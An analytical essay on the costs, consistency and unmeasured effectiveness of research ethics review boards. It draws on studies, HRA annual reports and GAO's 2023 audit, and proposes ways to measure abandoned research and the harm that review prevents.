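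The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) repeats the finding that researchers spend more than 40% of their research time on administration, and gives expected costs for particular rules. Universities that receive more than $100 million a year in federal research funds expected to spend an average of $444,008 in one year on disclosures for research security, and nearly $1.4 million a year on NIH's data-sharing policy. Both rules are recent, so a university can compare its spending before and after. Universities can't do the same for IRB review because it began half a century ago, and they have no recent spending from before it to use as a baseline.

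### Why the total is unknown

Silberman and Kahn (2011) looked for all the primary data on what IRB review costs. They searched PubMed, the main index of medical research, followed up references, and found 52 studies. They defined costs broadly, as time, money, or limits on what a study could investigate, but counted a cost as burdensome only if it added nothing to participants' protection.

Even by that standard, they thought there was enough evidence to show that review imposes a burden. Boards that received identical protocols sometimes demanded different and even competing revisions, which can't all have been necessary. Some boards' decisions conflicted with federal guidance. Boards also differed in efficiency, and waiting for approval had delayed the start of some projects.

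Silberman and Kahn concluded, however, that the data were too limited to give a valid estimate of the burden or to serve as a basis for reform. Their definition of burden makes it especially hard to estimate, because an evaluator can't work out how much of a board's cost is wasted without knowing how much protection the rest provided, and hardly anyone has measured that. There was also no national system for collecting the data. IFP calls the review a meta-analysis and cites it in support of reform, which goes further than Silberman and Kahn did.

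Their one exception was multicenter research, where they judged that review by several local boards was likely to be burdensome. That conclusion needs less evidence, because an evaluator only has to know whether additional boards add any protection, not how much protection review provides in total.

*The Cost of Institutional Review Board Procedures in Multicenter Observational Research* describes an observational study of addiction treatment that a university board had already approved. The boards at all eight participating medical centers still insisted on full reviews of their own. The nine sites exchanged more than 15,000 pages, and boards repeatedly disagreed about the formatting of consent procedures and questionnaires, but the study's essential procedures never changed. The researchers estimated that the extra reviews cost $56,191 in 2001 dollars, or 16.8% of the grant's budget over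 the same period.

The project itself would probably have saved less than 16.8% without those reviews. More than half of the total, $29,824, was spending by the boards, which institutions normally cover from overhead. The researchers estimated that spending from the average cost per action at boards of similar size, but a board doesn't cut its payroll when it handles one fewer study. They add that no participant was harmed, but harm was unlikely in a low-risk observational study, whatever the boards did.

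Researchers still disagree about whether review delays research. In *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, a critic of IRBs replies to Tsan, a commentator who had found "no evidence" that review delays clinical trials. The critic cites a large multisite study in which the median time from the kickoff call to the central board's approval was 216 days. This is good evidence of a long wait but weaker evidence that the board caused it, since some of that time was spent on other people's work.

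### What a single bad case can show

In IFP's most striking case, a rare-disease study that used only existing biobank samples took 2.5 years to win approval. The university discouraged the investigators from writing their own application and made them go through an "IRB writer" on its staff. The first draft took six months. The investigators then faced contradictory edits and changing requirements, all through the same writer. IFP later described the protocol, without names, to an accredited independent board, which thought that the study would almost certainly have been exempt and that its review would have cost $1,105 and taken about seven days.

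A case like this proves that such delays can happen and can show why, but it can't show how often they occur. Here, much of the trouble came from a compulsory intermediary, so adding board members would not have fixed it. IFP, which was arguing that researchers should be free to choose their board, collected the case through informal interviews, and people with bad experiences have more reason to talk than people whose approval was quick. The independent board's estimate is also untested, because that board never processed the application.

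To learn how common these delays are, IFP would have needed a random sample of all the biobank studies at several universities. Such a study may also need to offer anonymity, because most of the researchers IFP interviewed feared for their funding or careers and would criticize their own board only anonymously.

### Research that changes or disappears

Some research goes ahead, but in a worse form. Undark describes a trial, published in 1988, of aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase for heart attacks. Harvard's board approved a four-page consent form for patients receiving emergency care. The United States had about 20,000 eligible patients a month and enrolled an average of 12, while Britain, which didn't require a lengthy form, enrolled 180. The form plausibly caused much of that gap, but British hospitals may also have been keener on a trial organized from Oxford.

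Other research stops because regulators punish the institution. Around 2000, a man complained that a genetics researcher had obtained information about him through a family-history questionnaire without his consent. The government halted that study and more than a thousand others, some with little or no connection to genetics. The halted studies are easier to count than the effects of the caution that followed. Greg Koski, who took over OHRP in 2000, wrote that the suspensions created "a climate of fear" in which boards impeded research without protecting participants any better.

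Institutions sometimes give up research before any board sees it, and possibly before anyone writes a protocol. According to the National Academies, some small and medium-sized institutions tolerate so little compliance risk that they decline research that carries even a slight risk.

There is very little data on how much research is lost. Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, found 198 empirical studies of ethics review, only two of which used longitudinal data. In one of these, Denham and colleagues traced the projects that a single British committee approved between 1970 and 1978. Researchers had completed 43% and abandoned 20%, and most of the rest were still under way. Since every project had approval, refusal can't explain why some were abandoned, but a lack of money, staff or willing patients might.

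Some of the money spent on review boards is also wasted on research that never takes place. *Characteristics and Causes for Non-Accrued Clinical Research* counts 144 studies at Northwestern University that closed in 2010 and 2011 without enrolling anybody, compared with 704 that had enrolled participants. Besides their initial reviews, the 144 studies generated 607 further submissions, such as annual renewals and safety reports.

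Surveys of researchers offer just as little evidence. Zach Warren, then a doctoral student at Georgetown University, surveyed investigators whose studies had gone through the university's review board. According to Relias Media's *Researcher promotes IRB efficiency rating system*, 23% said that review had delayed their research, and 6% said they had changed their work. The survey covered one university and only people who had submitted a study, so it left out anyone deterred by the prospect of review. Warren was also campaigning for a system that would rate boards on efficiency.

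*The institutional review board is an impediment to human research* argues that scientists choose animal experiments over clinical research partly because approval is easier to get. This is an informed opinion about motives, and the paper does not count how many scientists have switched.

### How to count abandoned research

The cheapest way to estimate how many studies review stops is to record why researchers withdraw their applications. A count alone, such as the 48 withdrawals in the French records from 1994, doesn't show whether a sponsor ran out of money or a researcher gave up after the third round of changes. A board could offer a short list of reasons that includes "the required changes made the study not worth doing" and "approval would have come too late". It would also need to contact researchers whose files it closed for inactivity, because some will have given up without saying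 so. Someone outside the board should collect the reasons so that researchers can answer candidly. This method would still miss studies that researchers never submitted.

Anonymous surveys can reach those studies if they go to everyone in a field or on a faculty, not just to past applicants. Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* could serve as a model. It isn't about IRBs, but it draws on a national survey with 4,003 responses that included questions about academic freedom in research. A survey on review should include questions about particular projects in a fixed period, and about projects that researchers dropped for reasons other than review. Most research ideas never become studies, and without that comparison researchers may blame the board for studies they would have dropped anyway.

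A low response rate can make a survey's estimate of abandoned studies almost meaningless. Suppose 1,000 researchers receive the survey, 200 reply, and 20 of those say they gave up a study because of review. The rate among those who replied is 10%, but the rate among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 2% to 82%, depending on how many of the 800 who didn't reply also gave up a study. The true rate is probably nearer 2%, since people with a grievance are more likely to reply, but only a follow-up with a sample of the 800 could confirm that.

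Another approach is to compare what researchers planned with what they finished. Funded grant applications written before review are a better source for this than trial registries, because a plan registered after approval already includes the board's changes. An evaluator could take all the human-subjects projects that a funder supported in one year and check which ones changed their population or method, or never started. This avoids relying on anyone's memory. But to learn why a project changed or never started, the evaluator would still have to ask the researchers or read their correspondence with the board, and the comparison would miss ideas that never reached a funder.

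Changes in what a field studies can reveal losses that researchers don't notice. A student who learns that research with prisoners takes a year to approve may develop other interests, and would truthfully report never having abandoned a project. An evaluator can look for this effect when a rule changes for some institutions or topics but not others, as with the suspensions of 1998 to 2002. If studies with human subjects declined at the suspended universities relative to similar ones, and other research did not, the suspensions would be a likely cause. This comparison would measure the effect of a sudden tightening rather than review as a whole, and some of the missing studies may have moved to places without review.

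Not all abandoned studies are a loss. When a researcher drops a dangerous experiment because a board would never allow it, that is some of review's protective benefit. To separate these cases from the losses, an evaluator could mix abandoned plans with plans that went ahead and have independent experts rate how valuable and how risky each one was, without knowing which were abandoned.

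## What do modification and rejection rates show?

Boards refuse few studies. The Health Research Authority runs England's research ethics committees, and its *Annual report research ethics committees England 1 April 2023 31 March 2024* covers 608 drug trials that had received a provisional opinion. A provisional opinion means that the committee wants the researcher to address an ethical issue or supply more information before it decides. Committees later approved 574 of the trials (94%) and refused 27 (4%).

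Of the other studies that went to a full committee meeting, excluding databases and tissue banks, 70% received a provisional opinion at first review. This was down from 73% a year earlier and 74% the year before, according to the Health Research Authority's *Annual report research ethics committees England 1 April 2022 31 March 2023*.

First-time approval was also uncommon two decades ago. Angell, Bryman and colleagues report in *Never mind the scientific quality, feel the ethics?* that from October 2005 to March 2006, UK committees approved about 15% of applications at first review, gave 64% a provisional opinion and refused 8%. Researchers withdrew most of the rest.

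US boards publish less about their decisions. In *A snapshot of U.S. IRB review of COVID-19 research*, Taylor, Serpico and colleagues (2021) obtained documents on 194 protocols from six institutions, and 150 of the protocols had only plain approval letters. This suggests that the boards required few modifications, although an approval letter may not mention changes the researcher made earlier. Most of this research was also low-risk. Eleven institutions supplied summary data on 822 protocols, of which more than half were exempt and only 5% went to a full board. Because only a full board can refuse a study under the Common Rule, few of these studies could have been refused.

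### How counting rules change the rates

England's 70% rate of provisional opinions differs slightly from a modification rate. It includes researchers who only had to answer a question, and leaves out those approved "with conditions", who had to make small changes that the committee didn't need to see again. For drug trials, the rate of provisional opinions at first review is 100% by rule, because the committee must wait to issue its final opinion jointly with the medicines regulator.

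Timing can distort the figures as well. The HRA's 2022/23 report gives an eventual approval rate of 69% for drug trials with provisional opinions, compared with 94% a year later. The refusal rate only fell from 5% to 4%, so committees hadn't become more lenient. Most likely, about a quarter of the earlier trials were still awaiting a final decision when the HRA compiled its figures.

The French records from 1994 also show three times as many withdrawals as rejections, and some of those withdrawals may effectively have been refusals.

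### Three explanations for a low refusal rate

A board may refuse few proposals because researchers submit sound ones, because it lets bad ones through, or because researchers have learned what it will accept. Suppose three boards each review 100 proposals a year and refuse 4, a refusal rate of 4%. The first board receives 4 dangerous proposals and refuses them all. The second receives 20, refuses 4 and approves the other 16. The third used to receive 20, but researchers have learned what it refuses and now submit only 4, which it refuses.

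If researchers have redesigned their studies to be safer, the third board may be preventing a lot of harm that never appears in its records. But researchers may only have learned to describe the same studies in more reassuring language, or they may have given up good research along with the bad.

*Consistency in Research Ethics Committee decision-making*, by Angell, Sutton and colleagues, provides a little evidence on learning. In the study, three English committees each reviewed the same 18 applications in 2004 and 2005. According to the published table, committees rejected applications from researchers who were new to them in 6 of 30 decisions and from experienced applicants in 3 of 24. Learning would produce a gap in this direction, but the evidence is weak because half of the newcomers' rejections were for one application that all three committees turned down.

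A board could tell the first two explanations apart with test proposals that contain known flaws. To check the third, it would have to ask researchers what they changed in their proposals before submitting them.

### Why a high modification rate is just as ambiguous

A board that modifies most proposals may be catching real problems, or it may be requesting minor wording changes or information that a better application form would have collected. Researchers who expect changes whatever they submit may also take less care over the first version, which would raise the modification rate further.

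*Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?* describes a project in which staff called ethics officers read 100 applications before the committees did. The officers found issues in 87. Committees then approved 26 applications, gave 63 a provisional opinion and refused 11. The officers had found an average of 3.2 issues in the approved applications, 4.9 in the provisional ones and 6.9 in the refused ones. This is some evidence that committees respond to the quality of an application. But the approved applications had issues too, some of which researchers may have fixed before the meeting, so approval without changes doesn't mean the original proposal was faultless. The counts also don't distinguish minor issues, such as a missing date, from serious ones, such as a missing safety check.

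### What boards ask researchers to change

Much of what boards ask for is paperwork. Angell and Dixon-Woods (2009), in *Do research ethics committees identify process errors in applications for ethical approval?*, analyzed UK committees' letters about applications not approved at first review. Committees pointed out procedural violations in 74% of the applications, missing information in 68%, slip-ups in 44% and discrepancies in 25%. Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, infers from this study that most of the harms the committees identified were relatively minor. He adds that preventing them counts as a benefit only if the committees' judgment was right.

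Paperwork can still matter to safety. One committee complained that a researcher had left two questions blank and given too little information about the tests in the study. Until the researcher supplied the missing details about the tests, the committee couldn't know whether they were dangerous.

The US COVID-19 protocols show a similar pattern. Of the 44 whose documents had substantive comments, 42 had routine administrative deficiencies, such as incomplete staff lists, missing training records or materials that needed translation. Boards raised a general ethical concern, such as risk or privacy, about 15 of the 194 protocols (8%), and an ethical concern specific to COVID-19 about only one. Taylor and colleagues take the results as a sign that boards kept to their usual standards in an emergency. That is plausible, but the six institutions were volunteers from a consortium devoted to improving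 review, and the study did not compare these protocols with earlier ones.

*Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem?* (2007) classifies the ethical issues raised in 54 letters that three English committees wrote about the same 18 applications. Informed consent was the most common issue, followed by scientific design and then the care and protection of participants.

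Changing a consent document doesn't necessarily improve it. For *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) sent 12 UK committees the same application for a trial called WHEAT. The trial would compare two common practices, continuing or stopping milk feeds while premature babies receive blood transfusions. Eleven committees asked for changes to the documents. Ten objected to a passage in the parents' information sheet suggesting that babies outside the trial might face more risk than those in it. One committee thought parents could find this passage coercive, which is a reasonable concern.

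Another request might have done harm. One committee wanted the two-page information sheet rewritten to follow guidance for drug trials, but it dropped the request after the researchers cited evidence that people understand a study less well as the information sheet gets longer. If the researchers had complied, the rewrite would have counted as another modification, even though parents would probably have received a longer and less clear sheet.

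Boards could check their own edits by giving the original form to one group of people like the intended participants and the edited form to another, then asking both groups questions about the study. If the second group answered fewer correctly, the edits made the form worse. Readability formulas are easier to use, but they mostly measure the length of words and sentences, and a form with short words and sentences can still be confusing.

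### Do boards check the science?

A study that can't answer its question exposes people to risk for nothing, so bad science is partly an ethical problem. Angell and colleagues found that committees raised scientific issues in 104 of 141 letters (74%), although UK rules leave scientific review mainly to others. The most common topic was the sample. One committee thought a study had too little statistical power to detect a real difference, and another objected that a trial of a cream would deny the placebo group a proven treatment for no clear purpose. The rate for applications in general would be lower than 74%, because the sample excluded applications approved at first review and deliberately included extra refusals.

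Committees raised scientific problems in all 23 applications they refused at first review and in 24 of the 26 they refused later, but in only 51 of the 85 they eventually approved. These problems may have been the reason for the refusals, or they may have been one complaint among many, since the ethics officers found more issues of all kinds in refused applications.

US boards may pay less attention to scientific quality. In *Flying Blind*, Shum, Hey and colleagues (2024) looked for keywords on 15 aspects of scientific merit in the guidance for board members and applicants at 35 US institutions. Only 53% mentioned ways to reduce bias, such as blinding, and 10% mentioned control of confounders (other factors that could explain a result). The test was generous, since a single relevant word was enough to count.

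However, guidance is only indirect evidence of what boards do. An experienced statistician on a board will ask about bias whether or not the manual mentions it, and some institutions have a separate committee for scientific review. A manual can also mention blinding when nobody on the board ever asks about it. A study of US decision letters like the one by Angell and colleagues would be better evidence.

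### When several boards review the same protocol

The three English committees reached the same decision on 11 of the 18 applications. On one of the other seven, one committee asked for changes, one refused the study, and one thought it fell outside the committees' remit.

Even the 11 agreements are less impressive than they look, because all three committees gave most applications a provisional opinion. If two committees each gave 80% of applications that opinion at random, they would both give it to 64% of them. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect:

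kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the one outright approval in the published table is counted as provisional, pairs of committees agreed about 76% of the time, compared with about 66% expected by chance. This gives a kappa of 0.286, which Angell and colleagues call "slight" agreement. With only 18 applications, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.06 to 0.73, so agreement could have been no better than chance or fairly high.

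Larger groups of committees also disagreed. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) reports on two exercises in which the HRA sent one application to many English committees. For a trial of Chinese herbal medicine, 9 committees gave a provisional opinion and 6 refused. For a study of boxes meant to make it safer for babies to sleep beside their parents, 15 gave a provisional opinion and 5 refused. The committees knew these were exercises and couldn't question the researchers, which may have led to more refusals than usual.

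The committees differed even more in what they discussed. The 15 that reviewed the herbal medicine trial raised 130 themes between them, and only 8 of these came up at more than half the committees. Trace and Kolstoe scored each committee on the share of its themes that most of the others had also raised, and the average was 23% for this trial and 35% for the sleep study. The score measures consistency rather than quality, so a committee that raised a danger all the others had missed would score lower.

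WHEAT is a better test because committee members didn't know that others were reviewing the same trial, and the researchers could respond to the committees. Nine committees approved the trial and three rejected it. All three objected to the plan to enroll babies unless their parents opted out.

If there was one right answer, at least three of the 12 committees got it wrong. Disagreement shows that some decisions are unreliable but not which ones, and the majority may be mistaken. Hunter gives the example of an international study whose researchers blamed an overzealous ethics committee in New Zealand for delaying their work there. He argues that the New Zealand committee could equally have been the only one to recognize the risks. Agreement doesn't show that decisions are right either, because every committee can overlook the same danger.

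Defenders of local review reply that some variation is legitimate, since laws, patients and customs differ from place to place. Lopez-Baron, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval*, surveyed hospitals in low- and middle-income countries that had sought approval to join PARITY, a study of critically ill children that only collected data. The University of Maryland, which coordinated the study, had found it exempt, but 76% of the hospitals that answered the question required full-board review. About a quarter would not waive consent, and a third required a legal review. Some of these differences may reflect national law or local expectations about consent. (Only 46 of the 91 hospitals that sought approval took part, but this isn't a refusal rate, because the biggest obstacle for the others was a lack of time for research.)

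All 12 committees considered the same plan for neonatal units across the UK, so local conditions can't explain their split over WHEAT. A better defense is that reasonable people disagree about whether opt-out consent is acceptable. Angell and colleagues similarly distinguish differences in moral judgment, which may be unavoidable or even desirable, from carelessness, which committees should try to eliminate. But a UK trial at many hospitals needs approval from only one committee. If these 12 were typical, a trial like WHEAT would have about a one in four chance of refusal, depending on which committee reviewed it. Luck seems a poor way to settle a moral question that affects a whole country, and a national policy on opt-out consent would be fairer to researchers and parents.

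Having committees review the same application was slow and hard to fit into meetings, so the HRA has since replaced that exercise with an online survey of individual members about a current ethical issue. The first survey, on payments to young people in research, drew 207 members, compared with about 140 in a typical earlier exercise. The survey may be a better way to build consensus, but unlike the earlier exercise, it does not measure whether committees would reach the same decision on the same study.

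### Counting changes by importance

Boards could learn much more from the modifications they require by recording the reason for each one. Even a large system may publish little about them. The Health Research Authority's *Research Ethics Committee review*, a performance page updated in July 2026, gives the number of final opinions in 2025 (3,990) and the median review times, but not how many were refusals or what researchers had to change.

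Four codes would be enough to start with:

| Code | What the change does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical | Corrects or completes the paperwork | Adding a missing training record |
| Consent wording | Alters what participants read or hear | Rewording a claim about the benefits of joining |
| Study design | Alters how the study gathers or analyzes data | Enlarging the sample |
| Risk reduction | Makes a harm less likely or less severe | Excluding patients likely to react badly to a drug |

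Some changes fit two codes. Excluding vulnerable patients alters the design and reduces a risk, and consent-form advice about when to seek medical help could prevent an injury. A sensible rule is to use "risk reduction" whenever the coder can name the harm and explain how the change makes it less likely or less severe. Coders should also flag any change that makes the study worse. They need to see the proposal from before and after review, because a letter alone doesn't show what the researcher did in response. The same codes would work for AI projects, including those that Stanford's panel asked researchers to change, if "harm" included harm to outsiders.

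Suppose a board reviews 200 proposals in a year and requires 700 changes. Coders classify each proposal by its most important change:

| Most important change | Proposals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None required | 60 | 30% |
| Clerical | 60 | 30% |
| Consent wording | 50 | 25% |
| Study design | 22 | 11% |
| Risk reduction | 8 | 4% |

The board modified 70% of proposals but reduced a risk in only eight, or 4%. That could still be an excellent result if no other proposals were dangerous and one of the changes prevented a death, but it would be a poor one if 40 proposals were dangerous. The 4% figure is a much better starting point than the 70% for estimating how much harm the board prevented.

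The codes involve judgment, so two people from outside the board should each code every change without seeing the other's answers. The board should then publish how often they agreed on each code. Suppose both coders call the same 6 changes risk reductions, and each also picks 4 that the other doesn't. They agree on 692 of the 700 changes, or 99%, but on only 6 of the 14 that either considered a risk reduction. Kappa for that code is about 0.59, which suggests that the 4% depends partly on who did the coding.

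Shum and colleagues also used two reviewers, but they scored each disagreement as half a point and did not report how often the reviewers agreed. Their total of 3.5 institutions for control of confounders could mean three clear mentions and one disputed one, or seven disputed ones.

Coding would also let a board reduce its modification rate without worrying that it had become lax. If a better application form eliminated the clerical problems in this example, the rate would fall from 70% to 40%, and the board would still reduce a risk in the same eight proposals.

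## Does ethics review prevent harm, and why is there so little evidence?

Ethics review probably prevents some harm, but nobody has measured how much. Researchers have looked for studies comparing participants in similar research with and without review, and have found none.

### Fifty years of the same finding

In 1975, a year after Congress passed the National Research Act, the sociologist Bradford Gray reported that nobody knew how well review committees worked. Others have kept reaching the same conclusion. APS Observer's *The IRB Review System* raised the question for psychology in 2001 and rejected counting the problems boards find as a way to measure effectiveness. *Moving Beyond Compliance* (2007) reported that nobody had developed a robust measure of whether local review meets its ethical goals. Even Greg Koski, after running the Office for Human Research Protections, admitted that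 nobody knew whether the system was effective.

Emanuel and colleagues pointed out in 2004 that the United States had no count of how many studies were under way, how many people took part, or how many of those people were injured. Without those numbers, nobody could calculate an injury rate or how much review had lowered it. A federal registry now lists many clinical studies, and GAO counted more than 21,000 that were recruiting in the United States in October 2022. But as of GAO's 2023 audit, OHRP still did not systematically collect the number of participants or the level of risk in the studies each board oversees.

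In 2011, Christine Grady, a bioethicist at the National Institutes of Health, and her colleague Lura Abbott published a systematic review that found 43 empirical studies of US boards, on topics such as membership, procedures, decisions and differences between boards. Grady said that none of the studies "even attempted to measure" how effective boards were, according to CenterWatch's *NIH official sees need to evaluate effectiveness of IRBs*, which gives the total as 45. She and Abbott called for clearer expectations of what review should achieve, and for data on the risks that participants actually experience.

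Nicholls and colleagues searched more widely in 2015. They accepted English-language studies from any country and included studies of people's opinions about review, which Abbott and Grady had left out. They screened 4,234 titles and abstracts and kept 198 papers published between 1979 and 2014. None reported a controlled trial of review, randomized or otherwise. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none defined either term precisely enough to measure it.

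Most of the papers were about the boards themselves. A paper can appear in more than one row of this table:

| What the paper assessed | Papers | Share of 198 |
|---|---|---|
| Boards' structures and procedures | 104 | 53% |
| How boards make decisions | 71 | 36% |
| Differences between boards | 61 | 31% |
| Time taken | 54 | 28% |
| Decisions reached | 50 | 25% |
| Cost | 24 | 12% |
| Monitoring after approval | 23 | 12% |
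| Participants' views | 4 | 2% |

Only seven of the 198 papers studied research participants. In one, patients reported whether they had known they were in a study, whether they'd had enough information and time to give valid consent, and whether anyone had told them what to do if something went wrong. Their answers can't show what review contributed unless they are compared with answers from patients in similar studies that no board reviewed.

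Resnik (2015), in *Some reflections on evaluating institutional review board effectiveness*, argues that the usual studies of boards' staffing, speed or consistency can't show whether review is effective unless they also collect data on participants' welfare and rights. He suggests randomized trials, or studies that follow participants over time.

Relias Media's *Researcher* presents the more optimistic view that it is reasonable to expect high-quality boards to protect people better, even though nobody yet knows how to measure the quality of their reviews. This is a sensible working assumption for someone running a board, but an evaluator needs to test it. Donabedian's warning that good structure doesn't reliably produce good medical care is a reason not to assume it is true.

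### What GAO found in 2023

Federal inspections can't fill the gap, because they check whether boards follow the rules. They are also rare. GAO compared the inspections that FDA and OHRP carried out in fiscal years 2010 to 2021:

| | FDA | OHRP |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections completed | 1,599 | 88 |
| Share of organizations or boards inspected in a year | about 13% | less than 1% |
| Share of inspections that were for cause, such as an allegation | 8% | 67% |
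| Studies examined per inspection | up to 3 | 30 to 50 |

OHRP had only three or four people in its compliance division. Its officials told GAO that they hadn't moved staff to do more routine inspections because recent ones hadn't found major systemic problems. GAO replied that OHRP might not have found such problems because it did so few inspections.

FDA found violations serious enough for official action in 4% of its inspections, while OHRP found that the review board had broken the rules in 52% of its routine inspections. Much of the difference is probably due to definitions, since FDA's figure covers only its most serious category and OHRP's covers any noncompliance. OHRP also reads many more studies per visit.

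Neither percentage measures protection. The most common problems in FDA's warning letters were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures, and a board with poor minutes may still have made studies safer. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP, 2023) notes that FDA inspectors are unlikely to cite a board for misjudging whether a study's benefits justified its risks, which is arguably a board's most important decision.

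The agencies also choose which boards to inspect partly by how many protocols each board handles, and those counts are unreliable. GAO found that 96 organizations, with 301 boards in total, had reported identical numbers for each of their boards. One organization with eight boards had entered its total for every board, so its caseload looked eight times as large as it was. OHRP did not verify the numbers. An evaluator who used this registry to calculate injuries per protocol would have the wrong denominator.

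GAO found that neither agency had assessed how well review protects participants, although OHRP's own statement of functions makes it responsible for evaluating the department's protection programs. The department's inspector general had already recommended in 1998 that the agencies meet with boards to discuss performance measures, and in 2011 a presidential commission asked OHRP to support developing ways to assess whether the protections worked.

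### What happened to GAO's recommendations

GAO made four recommendations, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) agreed with them. One was that OHRP and FDA bring people together to examine ways of measuring effectiveness, and then implement them "as appropriate".

OHRP first asked SACHRP for advice. In October 2023 the committee recommended relying in the short term on what already existed, including inspections, accreditation and training, with more money for inspections. It conceded that these were only proxies for effectiveness. It also recommended consulting evaluation experts, developing common definitions and new tools, and funding research on how to measure effectiveness. It warned that boards might start "teaching to the standard", as schools do when officials judge them on a few test scores.

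The short-term part of this advice is weak, because more inspections and accreditation would produce more process measures. The evidence that accreditation protects anyone is mostly opinion. In a 2021 survey presented at OHRP and FDA's webinar, 73% of respondents thought accreditation had strengthened the protection of participants. Only 103 of the 253 administrators contacted had replied, and all of them worked at organizations that had paid for and received accreditation.

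The agencies also gathered views at a professional conference in December 2023, and the October 2024 webinar covered four possible approaches, from monitoring approved studies to judging the quality of boards' deliberations. GAO then closed the recommendation as implemented, while noting that HHS "did not implement new approaches at this time". The closure is defensible because the recommendation was mainly to hold discussions, which the department did. But anyone who sees only the "implemented" status could easily think the government now measures whether review works.

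The other three recommendations were still open in GAO's latest updates, from late 2025. OHRP had drafted a new registration form to get better protocol counts, but the agency's leadership had not yet approved it. OHRP was also working on a dashboard to help it choose which institutions to inspect. In December 2025, HHS said that staff reductions had slowed the work on protocol counts and would also affect the work on inspections.

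FDA has made more progress. It found that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years. Doing the same for every board would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times as many as FDA carries out. GAO expects to close this recommendation once it has seen FDA's revised procedures. These changes should improve oversight of boards, but they won't show how many injuries the boards prevent.

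### Why nobody has measured it

Evidence is scarce mainly because reviewed studies lack a comparison group. US rules require review for most research on people, so there are few unreviewed studies, and those are mostly the kinds least likely to hurt anybody, such as anonymous surveys.

Between 2004 and 2009, researchers in the SUPPORT trial randomly assigned premature babies at 22 US sites to higher or lower oxygen levels, to find out which would better prevent an eye disease that can cause blindness. Both levels were within professional guidelines. Fewer babies in the lower-oxygen group developed the disease, but significantly more of them died. According to GAO, OHRP concluded in 2013 that the lead site's board had approved consent documents that left out foreseeable risks, including the higher risk of death.

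Suppose the board had noticed the omission. Some parents might have refused to enroll their babies, but those babies would still have needed oxygen, quite possibly at a level within the same guidelines. Some might have been safer outside the trial and others not. The trial also led the American Academy of Pediatrics to change its guidelines in favor of higher levels. So although researchers had counted the deaths and regulators had identified the board's mistake, nobody can say how many deaths a better review would have prevented. (The parents still had a right to the information, whatever difference it would have made.)

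Serious harm is also rare, which means that a fair comparison would have to be very large. Suppose that 3 studies in 1,000 would cause a serious, avoidable injury without review, and 1 in 1,000 would with it. Review would then be preventing two-thirds of these injuries, an impressive result. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of studies needed in each group is roughly:

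7.84 × (0.003 × 0.997 + 0.001 × 0.999) / (0.003 − 0.001)² ≈ 7,800

That is about 15,600 studies in total, or the combined caseload of nine typical accredited academic organizations. Half of the studies would have to go ahead without review.

Rosenfeld (2020), in *Managing What You Can't Measure*, observes that there are no systems for recording how often research harms people, and that even if there were, it would be hard to attribute the harms to review boards. While revising the Common Rule, federal agencies considered making researchers report adverse events (any bad medical event during a study, whether or not the study caused it) to a central database. They dropped the idea after commenters objected that reports from such varied sources would not support general conclusions.

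The objection is valid for comparisons between boards, because a cancer trial will have more deaths than a diet study however well its board reviewed it. But the database would have supplied some of the basic counts that Emanuel and colleagues found missing.

Boards also share the job of protecting participants with others. A sponsor can stop a trial, a hospital can refuse to host it, and a nurse can notice that a participant looks unwell. Healthy Debate (2026) lists researchers' training, conflict-of-interest management, privacy rules and contracts among the other protections in Canada. If injuries fell after a hospital reformed its board, any of these might be the cause.

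Another obstacle is disagreement about what review is for. In *"We Measure What We Can Measure"* (2022), an interview study, Lynch, Eriksen and Clapp describe the struggle to define a good board. Under their definition, which SACHRP borrowed, a good board has well-trained, well-supported members who deliberate carefully on ethics and compliance, in ways that promote participants' protection and understanding, without placing excessive demands on researchers. This mostly describes who the members are and how they work, so a board could meet nearly all of the definition without preventing any injuries.

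The title of the interview study fairly describes what boards do. Nine of the 11 boards that GAO questioned collected performance data, mostly on the number of reviews, their speed, customer satisfaction and compliance with the rules. Three tracked unexpected problems, violations by researchers or participants' complaints, and one surveyed participants.

Boards have little incentive to go further. A board that published the number of injuries in its approved studies would be reporting harm, with no count of prevented injuries to set against it. Politicians and regulators have a similar problem, because testing a rule already in place might show that it doesn't work. Holly Fernandez Lynch, who co-chairs AEREO, contrasts policy with medicine, where researchers are supposed to test a treatment before doctors adopt it. Lynch (2024), *Defining and Advancing IRB Quality & Effectiveness*, describes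 the usual sequence in policy as a scandal, a plausible fix and a new rule, with data "maybe" coming later.

There was also little funding for research on whether boards are effective, according to one expert and an NIH official who spoke to GAO, and FDA said that it would need more money to do any. Ethics review can also hinder such research. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to follow approved studies over the long term but, as Nicholls and colleagues report, had difficulty getting ethics approval because the researchers running those studies had not consented to having their applications read.

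The incentive to measure whether boards protect people may be growing. Under the single-board rule, a hospital may have to accept the decision of a board at another institution, which gives it a good reason to want to know whether that board protects people. Some of the experts GAO interviewed thought the rule made measures of effectiveness more urgent.

### Reasons to think that review protects people

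The most common argument for review is historical. Before boards existed, researchers enrolled people without their consent and exposed them to risks that no plausible benefit could justify, and such cases now seem much less common. SACHRP thinks these problems have been "resolved or at least lessened", but it calls the evidence anecdotal and says better-educated researchers and greater openness in medicine may explain some or all of the improvement.

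The Tuskegee study shows why these causes are hard to separate. A news report led to its end in 1972, six years after NIH had extended its guidelines on protecting research subjects to the institutions it funded. Those guidelines may not have applied, since the Public Health Service ran the study itself. Publicity and public anger about research abuses also increased in the same years as formal review. The historical argument makes it likely that something in the modern system works, and review is a reasonable candidate, but we can't tell from it how much review contributes.

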